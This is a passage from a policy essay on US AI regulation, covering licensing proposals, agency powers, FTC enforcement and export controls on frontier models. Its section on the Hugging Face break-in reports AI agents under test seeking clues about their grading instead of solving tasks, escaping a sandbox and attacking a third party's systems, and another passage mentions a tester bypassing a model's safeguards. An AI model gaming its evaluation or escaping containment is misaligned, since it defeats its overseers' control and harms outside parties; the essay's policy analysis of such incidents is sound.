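- They could have to pilot a new system before making it widely available.

Legislatures or courts could also impose heavier liability for harm from a use that the developer should have foreseen but neither blocked nor clearly warned against. A warning buried in small print would not count as clear.

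Existing law would apply regardless of what the developer disclosed. In a 2025 episode of the Boston University podcast *Is Business Broken?*, Ozdaglar said that people need certification to give medical advice, but chatbots give any kind of advice. She said this was her mother's favorite use of a chatbot, "and that's not okay."

Guardrails and monitoring work best when the developer runs the system on its own computers. Once people can download a model, they can remove most guardrails with fairly little retraining, and the developer can no longer easily see what they do with it. Kim and colleagues therefore want every developer to assess a model's risks before release, and developers of downloadable models to be liable for foreseeable harm. They also want developers to notify the government when they release a general model. These duties apply to the model itself, before anyone has chosen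 a use for it.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, are skeptical of rules that cover all of a model's uses. They argue that such rules have to rely on features such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, which are often poor guides to harm. They also argue that tests of general abilities are only loosely related to how a model performs on real tasks. This is a good reason to test the hospital's finished tool on lung patients rather than trust the model's score on a medical exam. It is a weaker objection to testing for one specific danger, such as whether a model can copy itself onto other computers.

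### The narrow agency and Altman's license

Huttenlocher and his co-authors concede that the government may need a new agency for AI that falls outside existing fields and that audits cannot handle. They want its scope to be "as narrow as possible", and they suggest that its technical staff could also advise the FDA and other regulators. An existing agency could do the job instead, if it had the prestige to attract experts and no controversies that would hinder it.

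Much of the detailed work could go to a self-regulatory body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for brokers under federal oversight. Huttenlocher told MIT EECS that this would not mean "handing over the keys to the store", because the government would still charter and oversee the body. FINRA is an odd model for a plan without licenses, since nearly every brokerage firm must join it before dealing with the public. The brief mentions only two functions for the AI body, setting standards and overseeing how companies apply them.

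Altman's 2023 proposal would have regulated models by their capabilities, whereas the MIT plan mostly regulates systems by their use. Altman told the Senate that the license was for the far more powerful systems he expected later, not for the models of the time, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. A diagnostic tool built on GPT-4 would have had to satisfy the FDA under the MIT plan, but GPT-4 itself would not have needed a license under Altman's. The two plans overlap so little that Congress could have adopted both without much conflict. Altman's position later changed, and by May 2025 he was asking the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported.

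The plans also differ in when control applies. Altman's tests would always come before deployment. Under the MIT plan, the timing depends on the field, so the FDA would review the diagnostic tool before its sale, while a chatbot for planning vacations could normally launch with a declared purpose and some guardrails. A compulsory pilot would bring the MIT plan much closer to licensing if an official had to decide when the pilot could end, but the brief does not specify who would decide.

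Both plans put the burden of proof largely on the company. A developer seeking a license would have to prove its case before release, and the model would stay off the market if the evidence was unclear. The vacation chatbot's maker would have to defend itself only after someone had been hurt. Waiting until then may be adequate for an injury like the missed cancer, for which a court can at least order compensation. It works less well for a disaster that would cost more than the company owns, because any damage beyond that point costs the company nothing.

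The MIT plan, much like IBM's, has a gap in its coverage of experiments on unreleased models, because nearly all of its specific duties begin at deployment or shortly before it. The narrow agency would be the natural body to oversee these experiments, but the brief does not say whether the agency could inspect a laboratory or stop an experiment.

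## What existing regulators and courts could reach, 2024 to 2026

A plan like MIT's works only if existing agencies have the legal power and enough staff to act on AI, and both became less certain between 2024 and 2026.

### Powers and staff

In 2024 Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues made the first broad attempt to list the agencies' powers over AI. Their report, *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, was a joint publication of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, and the policy group Governing for Impact. It covered the White House budget office, the Departments of Labor and Education, the housing regulators and nine financial bodies, and recommended more than 80 steps that needed no new law. The government had never made a proper list itself. In 2020 the budget office told agencies to identify their powers over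 AI, but only the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, seems to have replied in detail.

Dobbs-Allsopp and his co-authors did not assess how well each step would hold up in court, and they expected the Supreme Court to make legal challenges easier. The Court did so in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For forty years, when a statute was unclear, judges had accepted any reasonable reading by the agency that enforced it. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still find the agency's reasoning persuasive.

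Suppose housing regulators issued a rule applying the Fair Housing Act's 1968 ban on discriminatory advertisements to software that decides who sees a rental listing. Before the ruling, the regulators' reading of the Act only had to be plausible, but now a judge has to agree that it is the best reading. The change matters less where Congress has been explicit. For example, a 2016 law sets out which kinds of medical software the FDA regulates, so the agency has less need to stretch an older statute.

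Courts would probably be strictest about licensing. The Supreme Court also expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) concludes that no agency currently has authority to license AI models, and that Congress would have to grant it to a new or existing agency. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow path to federal regulation of models that anyone can download. Using existing agencies therefore avoids waiting for Congress only while they keep to roughly the work they already do.

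Regulators also have fewer staff. In May 2025 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress that he wanted about 1,100 full-time employees, roughly 15% fewer than at the start of that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Says He Wants to Reduce Agency Staffing Levels by 15%* (2025). Godoy reported for Reuters that this would be the agency's smallest staff in ten years, but that Ferguson had "no doubt" it could do the job. Congress approved $383.6 million and 1,100 positions for fiscal 2026, according to National Law Review's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027* (2026). By May 2026 the agency had about 1,000 employees, by USAFacts' count.

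Ferguson has since asked for a larger budget. The FTC's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) requests $426.7 million and 1,183 positions. But he told MLex (2026) that he needed the increase to pay for expensive lawsuits and hire antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals, so little of it may go to AI.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau faced a deeper cut. In 2022 it had told lenders they must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when a complex algorithm made the decision. In April 2025 its new leadership tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees. A federal judge blocked the layoffs, but that July Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding by almost half. The duty to give reasons comes from a statute, and a borrower can still sue over it. But a borrower who gets a vague refusal letter cannot easily find out what the algorithm did, whereas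 a bureau examiner could ask a large bank to explain.

### AI with a known use

Existing regulators have the most experience with AI that does one job. By July 2025 the FDA's public list of authorized AI devices had more than 1,200 entries, about three-quarters of them for radiology. A typical device checks one kind of scan for one problem, so the agency can compare its results with those of doctors.

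The FTC's cases have mostly concerned what companies claimed about their products. The agency said DoNotPay sold what it called the world's first robot lawyer without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged in 2025 that it was 53% accurate on general text. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children.

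The Federal Trade Commission can act against an unfair practice even if the company has broken no promise. A practice is unfair, roughly, if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In December 2023 the agency used this power against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

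How far the FTC goes depends a good deal on who runs it. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving customers a tool for producing fake product reviews, and Rytr agreed to stop offering it. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. The statute had not changed by December 2025, but with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC cancelled the order on the grounds that the complaint had been legally inadequate and the order burdened AI innovation. Attorneys at the law firm Wiley observe in Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* that greater presidential control makes the agency's enforcement more responsive to changes of administration. A new AI agency would face the same pressure unless it had more independence than the FTC.

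States have some room to experiment. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from a company called Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Oversight loosens in stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterward.
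- From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Utah starts with prior approval and moves to after-the-fact checks as evidence builds up. Common mistakes should show up in the first 500 patients, but rare ones could easily go unseen. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has only about a 39% chance of occurring among them. That is probably tolerable for acne, because the AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. The list excludes isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. The same schedule would be much harder to defend for blood thinners.

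### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, on cybersecurity challenges. It had put them in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep them away from the open internet. The agents looked for answers online and for clues about how OpenAI was grading them instead of solving the challenges directly, according to MacCarthy and Beier. Nobody was monitoring them, and they had enough time and computing power to keep trying until they got out. They then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in an August 2026 investigation that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

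No sector regulator had an obvious reason to monitor the agents, which were not diagnosing patients or approving loans. Rules on permitted uses would not have applied either, because OpenAI had not released the models to the public.

Criminal law is also a poor fit. In his June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register), President Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking statute requires intentional access, and MacCarthy and Beier describe researchers who were careless, not ones who wanted the agents to attack anyone.

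MacCarthy and Beier expect such incidents to continue because companies cannot guarantee that a model under test will behave as intended, and every sandbox has weaknesses that a capable enough model might find. A company that put off dangerous experiments until the controls improved could permanently lose its place to a rival that did not, so companies all run the experiments anyway. MacCarthy and Beier therefore want policymakers to oversee the development of scientific protocols for AI research. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, also wants safeguards to cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors".

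This explains well why voluntary restraint is unreliable. Binding protocols would reduce the pressure American companies put on one another to cut corners, but not the pressure from foreign competitors. They would also need an enforcer with the power to enter a laboratory and stop a test, and no federal agency clearly has that power over AI.

Sector regulation can cover development as well as sale, as it does in medicine. A drug company must send the FDA its plans before giving an experimental drug to volunteers, and the agency can halt the trial if the risk is too high. Congress gave the FDA this authority. Experiments with general-purpose AI belong to no sector, so Congress would have to choose a regulator before granting similar authority over them.

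### The case for a new expert agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create one. They borrow the term "technical debt" from software engineering, where it means shortcuts that save time now but make every later change harder. They say regulatory debt builds up when the government applies laws written for other purposes and industries to a new technology. Congress never passed suitable rules for search engines, data brokers or cloud computing, and companies now build and sell AI through all of them.

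Their agency would do much more than Altman's. It would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, protect data from surveillance and theft, and prepare for future technology. It would therefore overlap heavily with the FTC, which already handles competition and privacy. A bill that broad also seems harder to pass than a narrow one, given how long Congress has failed to agree on privacy alone. But a law that dealt only with frontier models would leave the data and cloud markets as they are.

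In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that AI be overseen by an industry body like FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, and Altman praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart are skeptical, arguing that FINRA works only because it enforces federal securities laws under the Securities and Exchange Commission. The MIT brief included government oversight of the FINRA-like body it proposed, but AI has no equivalent of the securities laws for such a body to enforce.

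Some states have started to write those laws. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and Illinois will soon require independent audits. These duties go beyond sector regulation because they apply to developers regardless of what their models are for, but none requires a license.

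### California's lawsuit and Pascal's comparison

Existing law may do more about the break-in than the lack of a responsible agency suggests. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit relies on existing law, so the state did not have to wait for Congress or a new regulator.

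Suing over an experiment is not unusual in principle. If a chemical company's laboratory explodes and damages the house next door, the homeowner can sue even though the company was not selling anything. If California wins, a court could presumably order OpenAI to test its agents more carefully, and other developers would have good reason to do the same. Even a defeat might have some effect, because OpenAI may argue that nobody could have expected agents to behave like this, and no developer will find that argument easy to use again.

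Still, lawsuits set safety standards slowly. California sued four months after the attack, and a judgment, which may take years, would bind only OpenAI. Someone also has to discover the harm and trace it to its source. A company like Hugging Face can investigate a break-in, but a small clinic might never learn that an escaped agent had copied its files. Mandatory logs of what agents do, similar to those in Weitzner's 2008 article, would make such cases easier to bring.

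Alexander Pascal, a Harvard policy researcher, would treat AI much like any other product. He told Harvard Magazine that frontier models get a disproportionate share of policymakers' attention, since many people will encounter AI in areas such as healthcare, finance and employment. He thinks officials don't need a deep technical understanding of AI to regulate it. But he worries about truly autonomous agents and hopes the Hugging Face incident was "a wake-up call".

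Pascal's comparison supports the California suit, since courts hold makers of other products responsible for carelessness. It gives less guidance on prior approval, which the law requires for some products but not others. Testing a new drug on people requires going through the FDA, whereas anyone may write and test a spreadsheet program. After July 2026 it is difficult to argue that an experiment with hundreds of capable hacking agents is closer to testing a spreadsheet than to testing a drug.

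### Licensing without a licensing agency

By then the government had begun to control the release of frontier models, using existing agencies and laws. In his order of June 2, Trump asked officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order expressly did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

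Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The government said that a tester had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

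On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic on June 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In early July the administration approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

The legal basis for the Anthropic order was plausible but uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce probably relied on its export regulations, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Under these regulations, the department can send one company a letter that imposes a license requirement immediately, without public comment. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

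Export controls fit a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, better than they fit access to a chatbot. When a customer abroad asks a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's computers, and the controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of online software. The House had passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access.

After *Loper Bright*, a judge would no longer have to defer to such a creative reading, but the 2018 export-control statute exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review of agency action. The restrictions also ended within weeks through informal negotiation. A housing regulator's new reading of an old law would be much easier to challenge. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), Heath argues that a mandatory permit system would need authority from Congress, and that the administration is relying on broad executive discretion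 to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

Adam Conner, who co-wrote the 2024 survey of agency powers, called the result in effect a licensing system in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argued that after what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat a government request as truly voluntary. An official said in August that the framework was final, but the administration did not publish it. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), a Lawfare article, that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments.

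This system is in some ways stricter than the license Altman proposed in 2023, and it protects companies less. Altman wanted safety standards and independent auditors, so a company that failed could have learned which standard it missed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June decision "the worst version" of a licensing regime because it was made without formal tests or agreed thresholds. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but he wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies go to court.

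Nor would these controls prevent another Hugging Face break-in, because they cover the release of models rather than testing.
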